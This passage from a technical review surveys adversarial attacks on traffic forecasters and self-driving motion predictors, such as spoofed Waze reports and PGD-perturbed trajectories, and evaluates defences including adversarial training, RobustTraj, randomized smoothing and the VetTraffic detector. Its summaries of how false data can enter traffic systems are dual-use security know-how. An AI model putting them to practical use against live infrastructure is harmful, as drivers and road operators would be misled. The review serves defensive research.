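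Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Social Navigation*, used fake accounts instead. Their simulated drivers sent false GPS positions to the navigation app Waze, which then showed jams that didn't exist and changed the routes it recommended. Changing recommended routes comes closer to a physical effect than showing a false jam on a map, although the new routes affect traffic only if drivers follow them.

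False data can similarly mislead traffic signals that rely on reports from vehicles. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Qi Alfred Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) studied a system that sets green times from the positions and speeds that cars broadcast. In simulation, false reports from a single vehicle could make traffic flow 23.4% worse than without the system.

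These attacks deceived a service or a signal controller, and none optimised a perturbation against a neural forecaster. They show that false reports can enter a traffic system, which makes attacks on forecasters more plausible, but they don't show that anyone could deliver the exact values that PGD computes. The attacker in Zhang's corridor study also needs to control a roadside detector, and phones don't give access to one.

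### What weakens a computed perturbation

An attacker who drives a computed path has to reach each point at the right time. If a driver at 10 m/s reaches one point 0.05 seconds late and the next on time, the first recorded position is off by 0.5 metres, which is half the maximum perturbation allowed in the 2022 attack on motion predictors. At that speed, with two positions recorded a second, the noise that Tan and colleagues added to their computed paths would be at most 10 centimetres.

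The victim's sensors add their own errors, and its tracking software then filters the measurements. Suppose the software averages each new measurement of a parked car's position with the previous estimate. If one detection is 0.6 metres off, the estimate is off by 0.3 metres, then by 0.15 and 0.075 metres in the next two frames. Filtering makes the error smaller but longer-lasting. Zhang and colleagues note in the survey that tracking can carry an error through frames in which the attack fails.

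Combining sensors helps only if the software gives enough weight to the unaffected ones. Suppose cardboard shifts a car's position by 1 metre in the LiDAR data but not in the camera image. If the software weights both equally, the combined position is off by 0.5 metres. If it weights each by the inverse of its variance and the camera's typical error is three times the LiDAR's, the LiDAR gets nine tenths of the weight and the combined position is off by 0.9 metres. The test car in the cardboard experiment detected objects by LiDAR alone, so the trials don't show how much a camera would have helped.

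A brief error also loses influence as the input window moves on. Lou and colleagues measured this by using PGD to alter just one of the five past positions that AgentFormer uses. Altering the newest position brought the predicted path an average of 2.4 metres closer to the victim's planned path, compared with 1.3 metres for the position before it and 0.4 metres for the oldest.

Traffic forecasters take an hour of readings as input, divided into twelve time steps, so a false jam that lasts five minutes fills one step. To reproduce an attack that changes the whole input, an attacker would have to keep the sensor readings false for the full hour.

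In their survey, Zhang and colleagues criticise attacks that use a driven car because these attacks are shown to succeed only in isolated frames. The 2022 study is a partial exception because it tested one path against six successive predictions, but it used recorded data.

### The links that remain untested

| Attack | Source of the false data | Furthest effect shown |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified road sensors | Edited recordings | Wrong forecast |
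| Altered maps | Edited map data | Wrong predicted path |
| False positions of the car itself | Simulated scan distortion | Missed or misplaced objects |
| Painted vehicle | Pattern rendered into recorded images | Hard braking in the planner's output |
| Cardboard, one point | Real objects and a real scanner | Changed plan, computed from recordings |
| Cardboard, several moments | Simulated objects | Changed plan |
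| Handcart of phones | Real phones | False jam on a live map |
| Fake accounts | False reports to a live service | Changed route recommendations |
| False vehicle reports | Simulated messages | Longer delays in simulated traffic |

None of these studies made working road sensors report false readings, fed those readings to a deployed neural forecaster, and measured whether drivers changed routes. Such a test would also have to account for the drivers' reactions. If a false forecast sends cars onto another road, that road slows down, and genuine readings from it change the next forecast. Experiments on recorded traffic leave out this feedback.

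Research on self-driving cars still lacks an experiment in which a person drives a computed path, or places a computed object, while the victim car brakes and steers on its own predictions. AdvDO produced its collisions only in simulation. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* ran its models on live data from a vehicle, but their outputs did not affect how the vehicle drove. Researchers could run the fuller experiment at ordinary speeds on a closed test track, using random deviations of the same size for comparison.

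## Defences: training on perturbed inputs, smoothing them and detecting false ones

An operator who can't stop false data at its source can still limit the damage by training the model on altered data, smoothing inputs before the model uses them, or running a detector that flags suspicious ones. Any of these defences can seem more effective in tests than it is. For example, the flow-consistency check for crowd-flow grids rejected every ordinary PGD input but accepted most inputs from attackers who had adapted to it. A defence can also misclassify genuine events as attacks, causing a forecaster to miss real jams, when drivers most need its predictions.

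### Training against the worst case

In adversarial training, the model learns from adversarial examples so that it errs less on them:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon} L(x', y; \theta)$$

The inner maximisation attacks each training input $x$ with true outcome $y$, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation trains the model as usual, but on the altered inputs $x'$. Each update changes the model's parameters $\theta$, so the attacks have to be recomputed, and training takes several times as long.

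For a linear predictor with weights $w_i$, the inner maximisation has an exact answer. The largest error an attacker can cause is

$$|\hat{y} - y| + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The predictor from the FGSM example has weights of 0.9, −0.3 and 0.4, whose absolute values sum to 1.6. Its error without an attack is 1.6 km/h, so with a budget of 3 km/h its largest error is 1.6 + 3 × 1.6 = 6.4 km/h. Training against the worst case therefore favours weights whose absolute values have a smaller sum. With weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the forecast for the same readings would be 58.2 km/h, and the largest error under the same budget would be 0.8 + 3 × 1.0 = 3.8 km/h.

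The robust predictor is less accurate when a real jam forms, because it no longer has the negative weight that helps it follow a trend. Suppose the speed at the sensor has dropped from 62 to 50 km/h in five minutes and the next sensor downstream reports 40 km/h. The original weights give a forecast of 42.4 km/h and the new ones 47.2 km/h. If the speed then falls to 42 km/h, the errors are 0.4 and 5.2 km/h. Averaging the error over many ordinary hours would mostly hide this difference.

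### Which sensors to alter during training

*Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2023) applies this idea to traffic forecasters. Its method, RDAT, requires choosing which sensors to alter in each round of training. Two of the three researchers also worked on the 2022 attack that falsified readings from a tenth of all sensors.

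Altering more sensors during training made the forecaster less robust. The training error was unstable when 80% of the sensors were altered, while altering 10% kept it steadier and produced a better model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Changing readings by up to half the speed range at 80% of the sensors may also leave too little true information to learn from. Altering the same well-connected sensors every time worked less well than picking new ones at random.

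RDAT trains a second network, called a policy network, to pick the sensors. It reads the recent traffic data and picks one sensor after another, taking its earlier choices into account. Its reward is

$$r = L(\Omega_{\text{policy}}) - L(\Omega_{\text{baseline}})$$

where $L(\Omega)$ is the forecaster's error when the set of sensors $\Omega$ carries false readings. The baseline set comes from the saliency ranking of the 2022 attack.

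The subtraction is necessary because the forecaster keeps improving. Suppose the sensors the policy picks cause an error of 0.020 early in training and the baseline's cause 0.015. Later, the errors fall to 0.006 and 0.004. The policy still picks the more damaging sensors, but a reward based on its error alone would have fallen by 70%.

To save time, Liu and colleagues compute these rewards with random noise instead of PGD. The policy therefore learns which sensors do the most harm when their readings are noisy, and these may not be the sensors that do the most harm under an optimised attack.

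Constantly changing the altered sensors can make the forecaster forget how to handle earlier ones. RDAT counters this with self-distillation, in which the model from the previous round acts as a teacher:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \text{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X'), Y\big) + 0.4\,\text{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X'), f_{\text{prev}}(X)\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The first term compares the forecast from the altered readings $X'$ with the true future $Y$. The second compares it with the previous model's forecast from the true readings $X$.

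The tests used Graph WaveNet and a white-box attack with five PGD steps and a budget of half the value range. The attacker falsified 20% of the sensors, twice as many as in training. The table gives the mean absolute error when the attacker chose the sensors by saliency.

| Training | PEMS-BAY, no attack | PEMS-BAY, attack | PeMS-D4, no attack | PeMS-D4, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78 | 7.82 | 22.4 | 106.2 |
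| Adversarial, random sensors | 1.89 | 2.20 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| RDAT | 1.80 | 2.09 | 24.4 | 27.5 |

On PEMS-BAY, the forecaster's error under attack was 2.09, compared with 2.88 for the weekly average, so it was still worth using. But plain adversarial training with random sensors achieved at least 98% of RDAT's improvement on both datasets, and the remaining gap was smaller than one standard deviation across the five repeat runs. RDAT's advantage was clearer when the attacker falsified every sensor. Its error was then 14% lower than that of the other methods on PEMS-BAY and 3% lower on PeMS-D4.

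The test was adaptive in the sense that the attacker could use the trained model's gradients. But it was also easy, because the attack was the same kind as in training and the score was an average over the whole network, which can hide the failure of a single corridor. RDAT's error on unaltered data rose by 1% on PEMS-BAY and 9% on PeMS-D4, but neither figure separates jams from free-flowing traffic, so the results don't show whether RDAT forecasts real jams less accurately.

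### Motion predictors that draw random numbers

Many motion predictors are probabilistic. They draw random numbers, called latent variables, and turn each draw into a different possible path. The gradient used to craft an attack then depends on the draw, so the attacks generated during adversarial training are weak and the model learns little from them.

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which shares some authors with AdvDO, addresses this with a method called RobustTraj. The attack used in training replaces the random draw with the mean of its distribution, so every attack step follows the same path through the model.

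They also penalise differences between the model's internal summaries of the original and altered histories, keep unaltered data in the training, and add artificial paths from a kinematic bicycle model. These paths drift forwards, backwards, left or right without leaving the lane or hitting other cars.

An experiment with handwritten digits led to the penalty. Cao and colleagues trained a generative model to complete a digit from its top-left quarter. After training on adversarial quarters, the model ignored the quarter and drew a digit determined by its random input. A motion predictor with the same fault would ignore a car's past movement.

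The next table shows the error, in metres, of a small version of AgentFormer as the components are added one at a time. The attacker could move each position by up to 0.5 metres.

| Training | ADE, no attack | ADE, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 6.86 |
| Adversarial, random draws | 2.75 | 5.44 |
| Adversarial, fixed draw | 2.61 | 3.88 |
| + similar internal summaries | 2.29 | 3.76 |
| + unaltered data | 2.23 | 3.71 |
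| + artificial paths | 2.14 | 3.69 |

The fixed draw provides most of the robustness, and the other components mainly recover accuracy on normal driving.

For the full AgentFormer, RobustTraj lowered the error under attack by 46%, from 5.09 to 2.73 metres. The error without an attack rose by 3%, from 1.86 to 1.91 metres. The attack behind these figures limited only how far each position could move, so it could produce paths that no car can drive. Cao and colleagues also ran the 2022 attack with limits on speed and acceleration:

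| Attack | Maximum shift | Ordinary training | RobustTraj | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement limit only | 0.5 m | 5.09 | 2.73 | 46% |
| Displacement limit only | 1 m | 8.57 | 2.86 | 67% |
| Driving limits as well | 0.5 m | 2.62 | 2.14 | 18% |
| Driving limits as well | 1 m | 3.34 | 2.21 | 34% |

The 18% is low partly because it includes the error that the predictor makes even without an attack. With a maximum shift of 0.5 metres, the attack with driving limits adds 0.76 metres to the ordinary model's error and 0.23 metres to RobustTraj's, a reduction of 70%. For the attack without driving limits, the reduction is 75%. RobustTraj therefore removes a similar share of the added error in both cases, but the attack with driving limits adds much less error to the ordinary model.

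The attacks were white-box and used 20 PGD steps, and adding more made little difference, so the defence was tested against a reasonably strong adaptive attacker. In a simulation with a planner, attacks caused 10 collisions with the ordinary model and none with RobustTraj. Ten cases are too few to estimate a collision rate.

The training's effect on real swerves is less clear. The model learns to predict the recorded future even when the history has moved by up to a metre, but a car that drifts that far may really be changing lanes. The 3% rise in average error doesn't rule out a larger rise on lane changes, which make up a small part of most driving. These results date from 2022 and cover AgentFormer and the older Social-GAN, so they don't show how well the method works on newer predictors.

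### Teaching the model what a manoeuvre means

A second method from 2022 adds labels for the driver's behaviour. *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) places an autoencoder inside the predictor, similar to the one EL-Attack uses to compress a car's movements into a few numbers. In the predictor's autoencoder, one number represents the time gap to the vehicle in front, and three represent going straight, moving left and moving right.

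The method is semi-supervised because only part of the data is labelled. The time gap can be labelled only when a vehicle is visible in front, and the direction only when the intention is clear for long enough. Where labels are missing, discriminators keep these values within expected distributions. If an attack changes the predicted direction, training puts more weight on correcting that mistake, so the model learns to recognise the manoeuvre before it refines the path.

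Jiao and colleagues report errors 32% to 73% lower under attack, but their results include a smaller reduction of 26%, from 3.93 to 2.90 metres on Apolloscape. On unaltered data, the average error rose by 22% on Argoverse 1, from 1.43 to 1.75 metres, and by 52% on Argoverse 2, from 0.79 to 1.20 metres. Both rises are far more than RobustTraj's 3%. Mixing normal scenes into the training reduced them to 15% and 35%, but made the model somewhat less robust.

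They also tested whether a model trained on one kind of attack resists others. Each cell below gives the error in metres after standard adversarial training and after the semi-supervised method. The last two columns count only sideways or lengthwise error.

| Attack used in training | Tested on average-error attack | Tested on sideways attack | Tested on lengthwise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 3.76 / 3.24 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 2.66 / 1.45 |
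| Sideways | 4.28 / 4.02 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 3.01 / 2.52 |
| Lengthwise | 3.33 / 3.28 | 0.60 / 0.52 | 1.64 / 1.30 |

The semi-supervised method did at least as well in every case, though the choice of training attack often mattered as much. Standard training on lengthwise attacks beat the same training on average-error attacks in all three tests, including the one on average-error attacks. A version that used no labels did nearly as well as the full method in most tests, so the structure of the autoencoder probably contributes more than the labels.

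All three attacks are white-box and come from the same family. Their goals differ, but each can shift a position by at most 1 metre. Jiao and colleagues specify no other limit, so some of the measured robustness may be to movements that no car could make. Labelling the manoeuvre could in principle help the model recognise a real swerve, but they report no separate results for lane changes or turns.

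### Smoothing the recorded path

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2022 study introduced driving limits, also tried some simple defences. Their altered paths changed acceleration more often than normal driving does, so the team smoothed the positions with a moving average.

Suppose an attacker moves one position in a trajectory 0.6 metres to the side. Smoothing the trajectory by averaging each position with the ones before and after it leaves three positions off by 0.2 metres each. At two positions per second, this reduces the largest false acceleration from 4.8 to 0.8 m/s². But a steady drift across the whole history passes through the average unchanged, so an attacker who knows about the smoothing can use a drift instead.

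Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew about the smoothing and could compute gradients through it. They also tried data augmentation, adding random perturbations to the training paths. They chose augmentation over adversarial training because it needed less computation and was not tied to one attack goal. The table gives the average change in prediction error on Apolloscape.

| Defence | Under attack | Normal driving |
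|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing during training | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every path in use | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only suspicious paths in use | −12% | +6% |

The study's introduction gives the best reduction as 28%, not 26%. In the faked lane change described earlier, defences applied during training cut the leftward error from 1.27 to 0.91 metres. The self-driving car would still brake hard for a lane change that never happens, but at 6 m/s² instead of 12 m/s².

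The third row relies on the detector mentioned earlier, which flagged 88% of altered paths and 27% of normal ones. If one car in a thousand were driven by an attacker, the detector would flag about 307 innocent cars for every attacker it caught. That is tolerable when a flag only triggers smoothing, but a car could not use the detector to decide when to brake. The detector does not reliably distinguish an attack from a driver who swerves or brakes unevenly.

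These defences did worse when Cao and colleagues retested them on other predictors. For AgentFormer under the attack with driving limits and a maximum shift of 0.5 metres, augmentation and smoothing during training gave an error of 2.72 metres, compared with 2.62 for the undefended model. Smoothing only suspicious paths gave 2.58 metres. The original 26% therefore seems to depend on the predictor. Even in the first study, augmentation helped Trajectron++ most while smoothing helped FQA.

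### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the predictions. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) define the smoothed predictor as

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \eta)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x + \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

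Here $f$ is the original predictor, and each $\eta_i$ is a fresh sample of normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The number of copies, $N$, is 20.

A hypothetical predictor illustrates the effect of averaging. It predicts a path 3 metres to the left if a car has drifted more than 0.3 metres, and a straight path otherwise. It therefore predicts a straight path for a car that has drifted 0.25 metres, but an attacker who drifts another 0.1 metres moves the predicted path 3 metres to the left.

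With noise of 0.25 metres, 42% of the noisy copies of the original drift exceed the threshold, compared with 58% of those of the altered drift. The averaged predictions are 1.26 and 1.74 metres to the left, so the attack now moves the prediction by only 0.48 metres. But the prediction for the unaltered path puts the car across two lanes, and it is wrong by 1.26 metres if the car goes straight. With only 20 copies, chance also shifts each average by about 0.3 metres.

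Schumann and colleagues test two kinds of noise. Position noise shifts every recorded position independently. For ten positions a second and a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, this produces false accelerations of typically 61 m/s². Control noise changes the acceleration and steering instead, and a vehicle model calculates the positions. Their formula for acceleration noise of comparable effect is

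$$\sigma_a = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{H^3}\,\Delta t^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of recorded positions and $\Delta t$ the time between them. A one-second history of ten positions needs only 1.4 m/s² of acceleration noise, so the noisy copies still look like driving.

They tested Trajectron++ and ADAPT, another motion predictor, on left turns from a driving simulator and on recordings from German roundabouts. They generated the attacks with their earlier method, which keeps the past and future paths drivable. The table shows results for the best-performing kind of noise for each predictor, at 0.25 metres and without retraining. Each cell gives the ADE in metres before and after smoothing.

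| Predictor and data | No attack | Attack, up to 0.25 m | Attack, up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns (position noise) | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts (position noise) | 0.12 → 0.34 | 4.99 → 1.41 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
| ADAPT, left turns (control noise) | 1.17 → 1.16 | 1.87 → 1.51 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts (control noise) | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

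Smoothing lowered the error under attack in every row, by 2% to 72%. The abstract's claim that the method doesn't compromise accuracy on normal data is wrong for Trajectron++ on roundabouts, where the error nearly tripled. The wrong noise can also make an attack worse. Strong control noise raised Trajectron++'s error under the weakest attack from 4.99 to 10.60 metres. An operator would have to test each predictor to find a suitable setting.

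Researchers in other fields value randomized smoothing because it can come with a guarantee. For regression, existing theory defines a set that contains the smoothed output with high probability if the attack is small enough. Schumann and colleagues claim no such guarantee for motion prediction, and they leave open whether the set would be small enough to be useful, since knowing a car's future position only to within 20 metres wouldn't help a planner.

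They also don't say whether the attacker optimised against the smoothed predictor or only the original one. Their results suggest the original. With strong position noise, ADAPT's error on left turns was 6.58 metres without an attack and fell steadily as the attack grew stronger, reaching 5.72 metres under the strongest. An attack that starts from the unaltered path and is optimised to increase the smoothed predictor's error should not reduce that error. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. Until someone tests that attack, the reductions in the table are best read as upper limits on the benefit.

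Smoothing doesn't flag suspicious inputs, so it can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary swerve. But Schumann and colleagues suggest that the spread of the 20 predictions might measure the predictor's uncertainty, which a planner could take into account before braking.

### Comparing a sensor with its neighbours

VetTraffic, which Zhang proposed in July 2026, adds a detector to a traffic forecaster. For every sensor, the detector computes

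$$r_{\text{out}} = X - P_{\text{out}}X, \qquad r_{\text{in}} = X - P_{\text{in}}X$$

where $P_{\text{out}}X$ is the average reading of the neighbours downstream and $P_{\text{in}}X$ the average upstream. A third input measures how abruptly the readings change over time. A small graph network combines these clues and gives each sensor a suspicion score $s$ between 0 and 1.

Keeping the upstream and downstream differences separate helps because only the upstream difference is large at the tail of a real queue. A sensor there might report 25 mph, with 20 mph downstream and 66 mph upstream. If a lone sensor reports 25 mph between neighbours at 64 and 66 mph, both differences are large. A false jam across five connected sensors is harder to recognise because its middle sensors agree with their neighbours and its downstream end looks like a bottleneck beyond which traffic speeds up again. The detector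 then has to rely on patterns it learned in training, such as readings that change too smoothly.

VetTraffic doesn't overwrite suspicious readings with an estimate from the neighbours, since the attacker may have falsified those too. It passes the evidence to the forecaster through an adapter, a small trainable layer:

$$X_{\text{aug}} = X + \text{adapter}\big(X,\, s,\, PX,\, r_{\text{out}},\, r_{\text{in}}\big)$$

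$PX$ is the average of all neighbours. The adapter's output starts at zero, so at first the forecaster receives the ordinary readings. The forecaster has already had adversarial training on the congestion-shaped attack, and its settings stay fixed while the detector and adapter train on new attacks computed through the whole system. Training keeps the version with the lowest error under attack on validation data.

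### RDAT against a false jam

Zhang compared the defences under the congestion-shaped attack on one corridor. Each cell lists the corridor error with no defence, with RDAT, with adversarial training on that attack, and with VetTraffic.

| Forecaster | METR-LA (mph) | PEMS-BAY (mph) | PeMS-D4 (vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 30.5 / 28.5 / 29.3 / 26.6 | 41.1 / 39.7 / 14.3 / 11.9 | 61.5 / 77.2 / 36.5 / 32.2 |
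| STGCN | 29.7 / 33.0 / 26.4 / 26.4 | 47.3 / 45.5 / 13.7 / 12.6 | 64.8 / 65.9 / 26.6 / 19.9 |
| DCRNN | 41.2 / 32.9 / 25.9 / 20.0 | 56.5 / 48.7 / 17.2 / 15.0 | 102.5 / 74.7 / 26.2 / 24.2 |
| STTN | 29.3 / 30.7 / 20.9 / 21.8 | 40.2 / 20.4 / 7.1 / 5.6 | 36.9 / 13.6 / 17.5 / 17.2 |
| STAGGCN | 105.0 / 97.2 / 59.3 / 50.0 | 76.4 / 72.0 / 34.2 / 27.1 | 137.2 / 145.0 / 32.8 / 32.4 |

RDAT barely helps in most settings. It lowers the error by a median of about 6%, and in five of the 15 settings the error is higher than with no defence. It does better with STTN, halving that model's error on PEMS-BAY and giving the lowest error of all on PeMS-D4, so Zhang's description of RDAT as nearly useless here is too strong for STTN. Its failure elsewhere could have several causes. The congestion-shaped attack has no cap on size and alters connected sensors, whereas RDAT's training used capped changes to varying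 sets of sensors.

Adversarial training on the same attack works far better, cutting the undefended error by a median of 55%. VetTraffic improves on this in 13 of the 15 settings, by a median of 12%. On METR-LA, it ties for STGCN and does slightly worse for STTN. Zhang describes METR-LA as the noisiest network, which makes false readings harder to tell from genuine ones. Most of the protection therefore comes from training on the right attack, and the detector adds less.

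Zhang argues that detection generalises better than adversarial training because the detector learns what a traffic violation looks like. The evidence is a test in which the false jam spread further beyond the corridor than in training. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, VetTraffic's advantage grew from 2.7 to 3.5 mph as the surrounding halo widened from one link to three. For STGCN, it grew from 1.1 to 3.3 mph at two links, then shrank to 2.0 mph at three. VetTraffic's own error for STGCN rose from 12.6 to 32.8 mph over the same range, so it did not generalise well in that case. The test is also a mild one, because it only widens a familiar attack.

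### An attacker who tries to avoid suspicion

The main results already assume an attacker with full access to the detector and forecaster. In a harder test, the attacker also kept the suspicion score low while falsifying the forecast. This raised VetTraffic's error for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY from 11.9 to 13.6 mph, removing about three quarters of its advantage over adversarial training alone, which had an error of 14.2 mph.

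Another test checked for gradient masking, where a defence appears robust only because it gives the attacker useless gradients. The error rose steadily from 5.1 to 23.8 as the number of attack steps increased from 10 to 80. Zhang takes this as evidence that the gradients are useful, which is reasonable. However, the main comparison stops at 40 steps, so its figures don't represent the worst case, since the error was still rising at 80. Zhang gives no figure for adversarial training alone at 80 steps.

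VetTraffic is the only one of these traffic defences that was tested on genuine slowdowns. Its detector flagged 62% to 100% of attacks and none of the slowest quarter of unaltered inputs. A randomly chosen attack had a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine input at least 99.6% of the time.

That is encouraging, but the slowest quarter of inputs is mostly routine slow traffic, which forms gradually and resembles the training data. A crash that stops one carriageway within minutes is more likely to resemble a false reading, because speeds drop suddenly and differ sharply from those nearby. Zhang acknowledges that the detector could wrongly flag such a crash. Testing it on recorded crashes would show how many it mistakes for attacks.

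### Five miles of freeway

Zhang works through one attack on a five-sensor corridor in the Bay Area, with Graph WaveNet as the forecaster. Traffic actually moves at 68.1 mph. The attacker lowers the reported speed from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which looks like the start of ordinary congestion. The undefended forecast drops to 31 mph. After adversarial training on this attack, the forecast is 53.9 mph, and with VetTraffic it is 60.3 mph.

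At a speed of $v$ mph, five miles take $60 \times 5 / v$ minutes:

| Speed used | mph | Time for five miles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 68.1 | 4 min 24 s | – |
| Forecast, no defence | 31 | 9 min 41 s | 120% |
| Forecast, adversarial training | 53.9 | 5 min 34 s | 26% |
| Forecast, VetTraffic | 60.3 | 4 min 59 s | 13% |
| False reading itself | 58.6 | 5 min 7 s | 16% |

Zhang reports that the attack inflates the adversarially trained model's travel time estimate by 26%, enough to trigger rerouting. Without a defence, the estimate more than doubles. After adversarial training, the attack still adds 70 seconds, and whether that diverts anyone depends on how good the alternative route is.

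A forecaster that repeated the false reading (last row) would be 9.5 mph too low, while the adversarially trained one is 14.2 mph too low. Most of the error arises because the model predicts a severe jam from a mild slowdown, and adversarial training only partly prevents this. VetTraffic's forecast is 1.7 mph closer to the true speed than the false reading is, although its suspicion score for the corridor rises from 0 to 1.

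An operator with a detector that reliable could ignore the flagged sensors and use the weekly average instead, but drivers would then get no warning if a real jam formed while those sensors were flagged.
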